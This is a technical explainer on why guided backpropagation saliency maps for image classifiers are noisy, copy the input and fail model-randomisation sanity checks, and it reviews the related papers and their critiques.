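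A filter at the end of the backward pass can't stop noise from building up on the way down. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* reports that background gradients in an Inception-v4 network were relatively small in the upper layers and grew towards the pixels. RectGrad, the paper's remedy, therefore removes signals at every ReLU. Write a for the ReLU's output in the forward pass, g for the top gradient and τ for a threshold:

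r = g if a · g > τ, and r = 0 otherwise.

The product a · g estimates how much the unit contributes to the score. A unit with an output of 2 and a top gradient of 1 has a product of 2, so its signal passes if τ = 1 but not if τ = 3. At the input layer, RectGrad multiplies the result by the image and removes negative values.

With τ = 0, a signal passes only if both a and g are positive, which is the guided rule. RectGrad then equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the image, with negative values removed. A higher threshold also blocks positive signals from units that contribute little.

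In practice, the threshold is a percentile of the products in each layer. Most of the products are zero because most ReLU outputs are zero. For a photograph of a butterfly, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles and looked like those of guided backpropagation. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the map showed the butterfly with some nearby flowers or grass, and above the 95th it showed mainly the spots on the wings. Most comparisons used the 98th percentile. Maps at this setting are sparse partly because the threshold is so high, so a clean background isn't evidence that the network ignored the background.

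One test in the paper depends less on how the maps look. The researchers replaced the lowest-scoring pixels of CIFAR-10 images with a constant, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. RectGrad scored 0.34, guided backpropagation 0.43, the true gradient 0.45 and randomly chosen pixels 0.44, where lower is better. RectGrad was therefore better at identifying pixels that mattered little to the network's accuracy. However, like guided backpropagation, it discards evidence against the class.

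### Sharing the gradient within a pooling window

Thresholding makes RectGrad's maps rough, so the paper also offers a smoother rule for max-pooling, taken from earlier work by Montavon and colleagues. This rule, proportional redistribution, divides the gradient from the layer above among the cells of a window in proportion to their activations. In a window with activations of 1, 7, 3 and 2, which add up to 13, the 7 receives 7/13 of the gradient, or about 54%. The other cells receive about 8%, 23% and 15%.

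This rule fills the gaps that cause the checkerboard, and a small change in the activations no longer moves the whole signal. But it also gives part of the signal to cells whose true derivative is zero. In the random-patch test, RectGrad with proportional redistribution placed less of its total score in the patch than any other method, though DeepLIFT came close.

### Repairing strided convolutions

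Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove the checkerboard from strided convolutions in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, mainly for maps of hidden layers:

- **Backward hook.** Compute the usual gradient at the strided convolution, make copies shifted by one position to the side, down and diagonally, and average all four versions. In the example with filter rows (1 1) and (1 −1), every pixel then receives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the pattern disappears. The network's predictions stay the same.
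- **Forward hook.** Run the convolution on four shifted copies of its input and average the outputs. The gradient of this layer is then smooth without any change to the backward pass, but the network itself is different.
- **Surrogate path.** Replace the strided convolution with a convolution of stride one, a bilinear reduction in size and another convolution of stride one. Train the two new convolutions to reproduce the original layer's output, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

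The surrogate paths preserved the networks' behaviour well. A ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.15% to 76.05%, and a ResNet-34's from 73.29% to 73.12%. With the forward hook, the ResNet-34's accuracy fell to 53.25%, so a map of the altered network would be little help in understanding the original.

Smoother maps did not do better on both halves of the faithfulness test. Using DeepLIFT in hidden layers, and averaging over the ImageNet networks, Herdt and colleagues compared each remedy with the original network:

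| Remedy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate path | 2.14% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Backward hook | 0.84% higher | 16.2% higher |
| Forward hook | 7.02% lower | 44.2% higher |

Insertion improved slightly for two remedies, but deletion became worse for all three. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make the original network rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours, while the surrogate relies on neighbouring pixels more evenly. If so, part of the checkerboard reflects how the network uses the image, and smoothing it away makes the map rank pixels less accurately for deletion.

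## Why does guided backpropagation redraw the input image?

Guided backpropagation redraws the input because it adds up the filters that fired on each part of the image, and a filter fires when it resembles the part it covers. The backward ReLU removes all negative weights from this sum, so the resemblances accumulate instead of cancelling. The choice of class changes the weights but has little effect on the total. Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel derived this result in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), first for a network with random weights, which has not learned to distinguish any classes.

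### Adding up the filters that fired

The network has one convolution layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Take a single image patch y and N filters w₁, ..., w_N, each with p weights. Filter i fires on the patch if wᵢ · y > 0. Write vᵢ for the weight that connects its output at this patch to the chosen logit. There are no other layers in between, so vᵢ is also the top gradient at the ReLU. The patch's contribution to the map is

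- **True gradient:** Σ vᵢ · 1[wᵢ · y > 0] · wᵢ
- **Guided backpropagation:** Σ max(vᵢ, 0) · 1[wᵢ · y > 0] · wᵢ

The full map puts each patch's contribution back in its place and adds them where patches overlap.

If all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, the multiplier max(v, 0) has a mean of c/√(2π), or about 0.4c.

To average the filters, split each one into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Whether a filter fires depends only on the part along the patch. The parts at right angles still point equally in all directions, so they average to zero. The parts along the patch are positive for every filter that fires. If silent filters count as zero, their mean is also c/√(2π). Because v and w are independent, the two means multiply, and for large N the guided sum approaches

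N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖,

which is a rescaled copy of the patch. The formula contains nothing about the class, since the weights for every class come from the same distribution. In the true gradient, v has a mean of zero, so the whole sum does too, and only random variation is left.

The effect appears in a two-pixel patch, (1, 1), with just four active filters: (1, 2), (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (2, −1). Suppose class B's top gradients are the reverse of class A's.

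| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Top gradients | 1, −1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| True gradient | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

The true gradients are opposites, and both are at right angles to the patch. The guided results both point partly towards (1, 1), even though the two classes give every filter weights of opposite sign. With more filters, both guided results would align more closely with the patch.

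### Why small filters help

The sum contains random errors, which shrink relative to the copy of the patch as N grows. Nie and colleagues estimate that reducing the error to ε requires on the order of p/ε² filters, ignoring constant factors. For a 3×3 colour filter, where p = 27, an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters. A unit in a fully connected layer has a weight for every pixel value, so p = 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. By the same estimate, an error of 0.1 then requires about 15 million units.

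Their experiments followed this pattern. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable tabby cat with 256 random 7×7 filters, but noise with 4,096 random fully connected units. They then reduced the photograph for the fully connected network to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 units, but the result was still worse than with a convolutional network of 64 filters.

Locality may not explain all of that last difference. Under the random-weight assumptions, the error for one patch is about π√(p/N) times the length of the copy. This gives 1.3 for the 70,000 units and 4.8 for the 64 filters. But each pixel in the convolutional network lies in about 12 overlapping patches whose errors partly cancel, reducing the 4.8 to about 1.4. The two maps should therefore be about equally noisy per pixel. However, the convolutional network's photograph was 224 pixels wide, and a larger picture is easier to recognise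 through noise.

### How exact is the copy?

Because of the division by ‖y‖, the sum doesn't recover a patch's brightness. The patch (10, 10) activates the same filters as (1, 1) and contributes the same amount to the map. Nie and colleagues obtain the original image only by assuming that all patches have the same length and by ignoring the image's borders. Without the first assumption, the result is closer to the original image with its contrast evened out from place to place.

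They thank Leon Sixt in the acknowledgements for finding an error in the proof of this theorem, but don't describe the error. In the published proof, the ReLU still removes only the part of a silent filter that lies along the patch, when it should remove the whole filter. This mistake doesn't change the mean, because the remaining parts average to zero.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove a similar result for any independent random filters that are equally likely to point in every direction, whether or not their weights are normally distributed. On VGG-16, they measured the cosine similarity between map and image, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Filters drawn evenly from a ring matched the image about as well as normally distributed ones. When each weight was drawn evenly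 from −1 to 1, which favours the diagonal directions, the match was much worse and the colours were visibly distorted.

### Max-pooling replaces the missing mask

The deconvnet has the backward ReLU but no forward mask, so its sum includes every filter, whether or not it fired:

Σ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ.

The multipliers are positive on average, but the filters now average to zero, so the result is noise. If a max-pooling layer follows the ReLU, the cell that the switch selects is positive unless all the cells in the window are zero. If each of the four cells in a 2×2 window had an independent 50% chance of being active, all four would be zero in one window out of 16. The signal would therefore nearly always reach a patch on which the filter fired, and the sum would again resemble the image.

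The match with guided backpropagation is looser than the derivation suggests. Nie and colleagues assume that a switch selects a cell if and only if the filter was active there, but on average two cells in the pooling window are active and the switch selects only one. They acknowledge that some active cells receive no signal and some inactive ones do. Adding filters doesn't remove these errors, so the deconvnet can't recover the image exactly. They suggest that this may explain the odd texture in the deconvnet's images.

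### Deeper networks

In a deep network, the top gradient at the first ReLU comes from all the layers above it. Nie and colleagues argue that when the weights are random, the gradient's entries are still roughly independent and normally distributed around zero, so the calculation for one layer still holds. In their VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

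Zheng and colleagues object to the assumption that the backward signal is independent of the forward pass. The guided rule in the upper layers has already made the signal resemble the activations there, and this makes the copy of the input better. For orthogonal filters of equal length, they prove that a top signal proportional to the activations gives a map at least as close to the input as a random top signal does. In VGG-16, they replaced the true gradient's rule with the guided rule in more and more layers, starting from the top. The map's similarity to the photograph generally rose with each replacement, and it was higher for random weights than for trained ones.

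A ResNet-50 gave pictures similar to VGG-16's, but with a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues suspect that the skip connections cause this texture. It could also come from the gaps that the network's strided 1×1 convolutions leave in the gradient.

### Training makes the copy partial

Trained filters don't point equally in all directions. The first layer typically learns to detect edges and colours, so a flat patch of wall may activate few filters or none. Nie and colleagues call the set of patches that activate no filter a "dead zone". These patches disappear from the map, and higher layers remove more of them. The map becomes an incomplete copy of the image, mostly outlines, and looks much like the output of a simple edge detector. When Nie and colleagues subtracted each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it, the result showed every change in brightness between the two, while guided backpropagation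 left out some of the background.

To find out which layers do the filtering, they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. The map lost more of the background as they extended the trained part from the first convolution to the fifth convolutional block. Training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference, even though these layers turn the features into class scores.

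They also randomised one layer at a time in the fully trained network. Randomising the first convolution made the map blurry. Randomising a layer in the third block gave a clean map that still had much of the background, and randomising one in the fifth block gave a clean map with no background. The early layers therefore had the most influence on the map.

Nie and colleagues explain the small effect of the class by looking at the first fully connected layer. Suppose that every unit m in this layer has nearly the same guided map, F(x). The map for a class is then

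Σ aₘ · F(x), with every aₘ ≥ 0,

which is F(x) multiplied by a positive number. Rescaling for display removes that number. In a true gradient, the multipliers can be negative, so the parts that the units share can cancel and leave their differences visible.

The only evidence for a common F(x) at this step is that histograms of the weights going into two units of VGG-16 look alike. This is weak evidence, because two units can have the same histogram even if their large weights are on different features. Direct comparisons of the finished maps are more convincing.

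### Comparing classes and fooling the network

For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed the maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the true gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, both in a VGG-16 with random weights and in a trained one. In the trained network, guided backpropagation had the smallest distance of the three.

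The small distances are good evidence that guided maps barely depend on the class. The large distance for the true gradient is harder to interpret, because two maps of independent noise are also far apart, and the true gradient's distance was large even in the random network, where the classes have no meaning. The test therefore measures how much a map changes, but not whether the change is related to the evidence for either class.

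Nie and colleagues also tested an adversarial example, an image with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. They altered a photograph of a panda until the trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The true gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same and still showed a panda. A process that copies the input would produce this result, because the altered photograph looks almost identical to the original.

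The panda is only one example. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked VGG-16 in three ways and found that all the existing saliency methods they tried gave maps that looked the same before and after. Both groups agree about guided backpropagation, but it may not differ from other methods as clearly as the panda example suggests. Gu and Tresp also argue that the values in guided maps retain some class information, and a later section examines this argument.

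### Is a partial copy unrelated to the decision?

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues reach a milder conclusion from much the same mathematics. They see the map as a picture of the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each pixel. A patch can appear only if it activated units along some path through the layers, so whatever is missing from the map may be information that the network discarded.

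They tested this by rescaling the guided map to the range of a photograph and feeding it back into a ResNet-18. When the network saw only the map, the features behind its decision stayed similar for some images and changed substantially for others. The network's original classifications were more often correct for the images whose features stayed similar. So the map can contain information about whether a prediction is reliable. But it doesn't explain why the network chose one class over another, since a nearly identical map for the other class would give the same result.

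The theory may also explain why such maps can do well on tests in which researchers hide the highlighted pixels. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the true gradient on such a test. According to Zheng and colleagues, high-scoring pixels are those that feed many active units, and hiding them disrupts the decision. A map could therefore highlight pixels that matter to the network in general without highlighting those that matter to a particular class.

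### How upper layers lose their influence

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that change the rule for backpropagating the gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied eight of them and found that the maps from all but one hardly depended on the later layers. They proved why this happens for methods that pass back only positive contributions, such as Deep Taylor Decomposition and a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

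In these methods, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. In this example, the matrix has rows (2 1) and (1 2), and the signals passed down from two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The table shows how the signals change over three layers.

| Layers passed | Signal for class A | Signal for class B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
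| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 37° |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 13° |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 4° |

Each new signal is a sum of the matrix's columns with no negative multipliers, so it stays inside the cone between those columns. The next layer narrows the cone again. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, meaning that it has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any signal v gives

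(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv)c.

The upper layers can then change only the number γᵀv, not the pattern c. Scaling the map for display hides that number.

Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows (1 −1) and (1 1) turns both signals by the same angle and stretches them equally, so they stay at right angles after any number of layers.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices and excludes some special cases, such as a limiting matrix with two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated random matrices with sizes taken from VGG-16. Products of matrices without negative entries converged to a single direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications. The simulation treated every convolution as 1×1, but larger convolutions that overlap only partly converge more slowly across the whole image.

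### Does this apply to guided backpropagation?

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation. Its filters keep their negative weights, and the backward ReLU makes the operation non-linear, so it can't be written as a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues say it fails differently and refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis.

The backward ReLU can still make signals more similar. In a wide network with random weights, two unrelated signals have a cosine similarity near 0. Setting their negative entries to zero raises it to 1/π, or about 0.32, because neither signal has negative entries anymore. The next random layer roughly preserves the angle, and its backward ReLU raises the similarity to 0.49. After each of the next three layers, it rises to 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74. The forward mask has no such effect, since it removes the same entries from both signals regardless of their signs.

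Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence in real networks. For each of 200 images, they replaced the signal at an upper layer with five random vectors, ran the rest of the backward pass for each and compared the results at lower layers. They tested a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

For convolution layers, they made this comparison separately at each position in the feature map, so two signals could agree at every position and still differ in which positions were strongest. In a second experiment, they checked for this by comparing complete maps for the correct class and a random one using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods, including guided backpropagation, scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4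 and 0.8.

Zheng and colleagues found a case in which the upper layers did matter. Setting most of these layers' weights to zero changed the maps of guided backpropagation and related methods much more than replacing the weights with random ones. Their explanation is that random weights still provide filters in all directions, while deleting most of the weights leaves too few directions to rebuild the activations. Neither change should matter under a strict rank-one explanation.

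### Methods that escape

DeepLIFT was the only modified method that didn't converge. It compares each activation with its value for a reference image and propagates positive and negative contributions separately, but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Methods that use the true gradient, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, also avoid convergence. So do black-box methods and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of the last convolution layer. Avoiding convergence doesn't make a method accurate, as the speckle in true gradients shows.

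Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers overlooked the problem. Researchers usually have no correct map to compare with, so they can attribute a strange result to the network. ImageNet photographs typically have one labelled object, and a picture of that object looks like a reasonable explanation for its class. In some applications the loss may not matter much. They give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough to predict the disease and nothing in the image points to a competing diagnosis.

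### Changing the map on purpose

In the panda experiment, the class changed but the guided map stayed almost the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the map without changing the class in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They tested six methods, including guided backpropagation.

They took two photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and computed the cat's map as a target. They then adjusted the dog photograph to minimise

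‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one, h the map, hₜ the target map and f the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output close to its original value. Since a ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero, it gives no information about how to change the map gradually. They therefore used a smooth substitute, the softplus, during the search and checked the results on the original ReLU network.

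For each method, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs for VGG-16. The changes were hardly visible and the predicted class never changed, but the maps closely resembled their targets. So the dog's guided map could be made to show a cat. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) had already changed maps without changing the label, but didn't include guided backpropagation. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) included it in attacks that needed only the network's output and the map, not its weights.

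The altered photograph still shows a dog, but this result doesn't contradict the derivation that guided backpropagation copies its input almost completely. That derivation assumes many random filters and that nobody has deliberately chosen which ones fire. In a trained network, the map depends on which units are active in every layer, and a search that targets the map can push selected units across their thresholds, whereas the attack on the panda targeted only the class. A guided map can therefore be insensitive to the class and still be easy to manipulate.

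Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect through the geometry of the network's output. Consider all the images that give the same score as x. They form a surface, and the true gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the score. For a network with softplus activations, the change in the normalised gradient is at most

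β · C · d,

where d is the distance travelled along the surface, C depends on the weights, and β sets how closely the softplus resembles a ReLU. A ReLU corresponds to an unlimited β, so the bound gives no protection.

A possible remedy is therefore to compute the map with softplus activations and a small β. When a unit's input rises from −0.01 to 0.01, a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, but with β = 1 the softplus slope rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. In experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps for all six methods, although the proof covers only the true gradient. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but this was considerably harder in the experiments. The remedy takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad, which gave similar protection, typically takes 10 to 50 of each.

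## Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

On standard image classifiers, guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which introduced the model randomisation test. Later work found that the result depends on the training task and that the test favours noisy maps, but neither finding shows that guided backpropagation explains a decision.

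### Replacing the weights

A classifier with random weights guesses no better than chance, so a map that explains what a trained classifier has learned should change when its weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the layer that produces the logits and worked down towards the input until no trained weights remained. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. After each change, they recomputed the maps for the same images and compared them with the originals.

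They randomised the weights of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

The guided maps showed "no change regardless of model degradation" in any of these networks under cascading randomisation, and almost no change when only one layer was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a Grad-CAM map, gave the same result, but the true gradient and Grad-CAM did change.

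Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. For one X-ray, they computed a guided map from the trained network and another from a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who used the map to check how the network reached its estimate would see almost the same picture if the network had learned nothing about bones.

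The theory of input copying predicts this result, but it also predicts that training should have some effect on the map. Nie and colleagues, and later Zheng and colleagues, found such an effect in VGG-16, whose guided maps kept less of the photograph after training, so the finding of no change doesn't hold for every network.

### Comparing two maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses four measures of similarity:

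- **Rank correlation with signs** puts the pixels in order of their scores and compares the two orders.
- **Rank correlation of absolute values** does the same after removing the signs.
- **SSIM** compares the average, contrast and pattern of the two maps in small windows.
- **Histograms of gradients** compare the directions of the edges in the two maps.

To calibrate the four measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value is unlikely to arise by chance.

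The measures can disagree, though. When a method multiplies the gradient by the image, the outline of the object can remain visible even if the gradient is random. Take three pixels with values 0, 0.1 and 0.9. If their gradients are 0.5, 1 and −1 before randomisation and −1, −1 and 0.8 after it, the products are (0, 0.1, −0.9) and (0, −0.1, 0.72). The absolute values have the same order in both maps, so their rank correlation is 1. The order of the signed values is exactly reversed, so their rank correlation is −1.

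Similarly, with Inception v3, a bird remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and from the gradient multiplied by the image after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also attribute the similarity of such maps to multiplication by the input. They add that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

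Whether a method passes can depend on the choice of measure. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, yet on Inception v3 its SSIM values were about as high as those of guided backpropagation, so a verdict based on SSIM alone would have grouped the two methods together.

### A picture that needs no network

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, so its output can't explain a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs, and the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except the edges and recomputed the maps, the guided maps looked much the same.

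The resemblance alone would not prove much, since a network could really rely on edges, but it does show how easily a viewer can be misled. Most people would expect to find the evidence for "bird" in the bird's outline, so a drawing of that outline looks like a good explanation however it was produced.

To see how a network can act as an edge detector, Adebayo and colleagues analysed one with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and an output that adds up all the ReLU values. A one-dimensional version is enough to show the effect. Let the filter multiply a pixel's left neighbour by −1, the pixel itself by 2 and its right neighbour by −0.5, and apply it to a row of pixels that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

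| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | −2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient of the output | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The row continues at the same brightness on both sides. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In the flat areas, all of these ReLUs are active, so the gradient is 0.5 whether the area is dark or bright. Just before the step, the filter response is negative, which turns off one ReLU and changes the gradient at three pixels around the edge.

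However, this example doesn't show why guided backpropagation fails the test and the true gradient passes. The output is the sum of the ReLU values, so the gradient at each of them is 1. Guided backpropagation therefore has no negative signals to remove, and the two methods give identical maps. The maps differ only in networks with negative signals, where the backward ReLU stops the filters from cancelling.

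### Training on shuffled labels

The label test keeps the training procedure but removes the connection between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

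The true gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more separate pieces. The guided map also changed visibly, but for a handwritten 0 it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only that map could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation fails their checks, but the label test supports a narrower conclusion than the weight test. The guided map did depend on the training, but it still looked plausible for a network that had learned nothing useful about digits. It is also hard to say how much of the change in any method's map came from the labels without comparing two networks trained on the real labels from different random starting points.

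A later test with random labels also changed the maps of an object detector, a network that both finds and classifies objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) trained a marine debris detector on random labels and noisy object positions. Its guided maps differed from those of a properly trained detector in strength and texture, with smoother features in place of sharp ones. The researchers concluded that none of the methods they tested failed, although for some objects the maps differed only in strength and texture.

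### What failing and passing mean

If a map stays the same after the weights are randomized, no one can use it to find a fault in what the network learned. A shortcut such as Birchfield's white square exists only in the trained weights, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't reveal it. The map may still be useful for other purposes, such as outlining objects, and Adebayo and colleagues allow that it may contain information about the network's architecture.

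Passing the test shows only that the weights influence the map, which they could do in a way unrelated to the network's decision. For example, a method could use the weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise. Its map would change completely with every new set of weights but would explain nothing about the decision.

### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps from a trained and a random network may both be right. An MNIST image contains only one digit. If a random network still forms a reasonable representation of the image, its map could highlight that digit, which is also what the trained network's map should highlight. ImageNet photographs often have a similar problem because one centred object determines the label.

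They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to test it. To correct for this, one would compare the trained and random networks on every task in which a given image could occur, and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)),

where x is the image, t a task, Mₜ the network trained on it, M′ a random network and S the saliency map. If Λ(x) isn't zero, the method depends on the network.

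To create tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's, they altered familiar datasets:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete.
- **Digits and shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy.
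- **Two photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet photographs together in random order, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and banana, the other from a group such as baboon and payphone. The label was always the class from the espresso group. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

In the half-digit task, the guided map of a complete digit clearly differed between the trained and random networks. In the other two tasks, both guided backpropagation and the true gradient highlighted the object that determined the label. For an espresso beside a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random ResNet-18 and one trained on ordinary ImageNet highlighted both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld therefore see no reason in such tests to prefer the true gradient.

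These experiments show that guided maps can depend on training, but they don't overturn the original finding. Yona and Greenfeld agree that the guided map barely changes for a network trained on ordinary MNIST, and a single task in which the maps differ can make an average over tasks non-zero. The result on the half-digit task is little help to someone with an ordinary digit classifier.

They also did not test whether the maps explain why the network chose a class. They always changed the network and showed the map for its predicted label or the true one. A test of the decision would keep the same network and the same picture of the espresso and baboon, but compute the map for "banana" instead of "espresso". A network that has learned to ignore baboons may have few active units where the baboon appears, so a map that partially copies the input would leave the baboon out. That map could look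 the same for "espresso" and "banana", as Nie and colleagues' comparison of classes suggests.

Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a method for debugging a network should depend on that network. Their larger complaint is that a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues criticise the test from another direction. They show that SSIM rewards maps that contain noise. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is

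(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, the expected value is lowest when it is zero, as it is for two maps of unrelated noise. In a test where low similarity counts as success, pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score.

A map that is only partly noise can also benefit. Suppose a method adds fresh noise with a variance of 9 to an edge detector's output, which has a variance of 1. Two such maps have a covariance of 1 and variances of 10, so if C is negligible, their similarity is 2/20 = 0.1. The method looks highly sensitive to the weights even though it never uses the network.

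Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of the true gradient's good result may come from its speckle. Guided maps have little speckle and don't gain from this effect. The gap between the two methods may therefore overstate how much more the true gradient depends on what the network has learned.

This may also help explain why guided backpropagation beat the true gradient when Binder and colleagues hid the highlighted regions instead of randomising the network. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies, one patch at a time.

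### How much should a map change?

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. In cascading randomisation, the lower layers remain trained for most of the procedure. If they don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no layer above them can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so the lake should have low scores both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

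Strongly active features also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and a random layer multiplies each activation by a weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. When the weighted sum of the larger activations is positive, the weighted sum of the smaller ones has only about a 3% chance of equalling or exceeding it. Skip connections preserve still more of the signal. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated, because much of the signal had bypassed that layer.

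These arguments apply to partly random networks, but guided backpropagation's maps for Inception v3 stayed the same through the last step, when every layer was random. The bone X-ray comparison also used a completely random network. Such a network has no trained features for a faithful map to preserve.

Binder and colleagues don't reject the principle behind the test, but they recommend using it only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass. Guided backpropagation has trouble even with this yes-or-no check, so their criticism makes the true gradient's success less impressive but gives little reason to discount guided backpropagation's failure.

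### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions in response to these criticisms. Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises from the bottom up, so trained lower layers can't keep supplying the same features.

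They tested the averaging on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with seven methods. It made the maps of gradient-based methods much more similar before and after randomisation, while the similarity barely changed for guided backpropagation. One would expect this if noise had improved the gradient's earlier scores. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so most of the differences between methods remained, at least at this level of averaging.

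Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

If 70% of a trained network's scores fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.94. If a random network spreads its scores evenly over the four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and q is about 0.47. A positive q counts in the method's favour, because a random network's map should be less informative.

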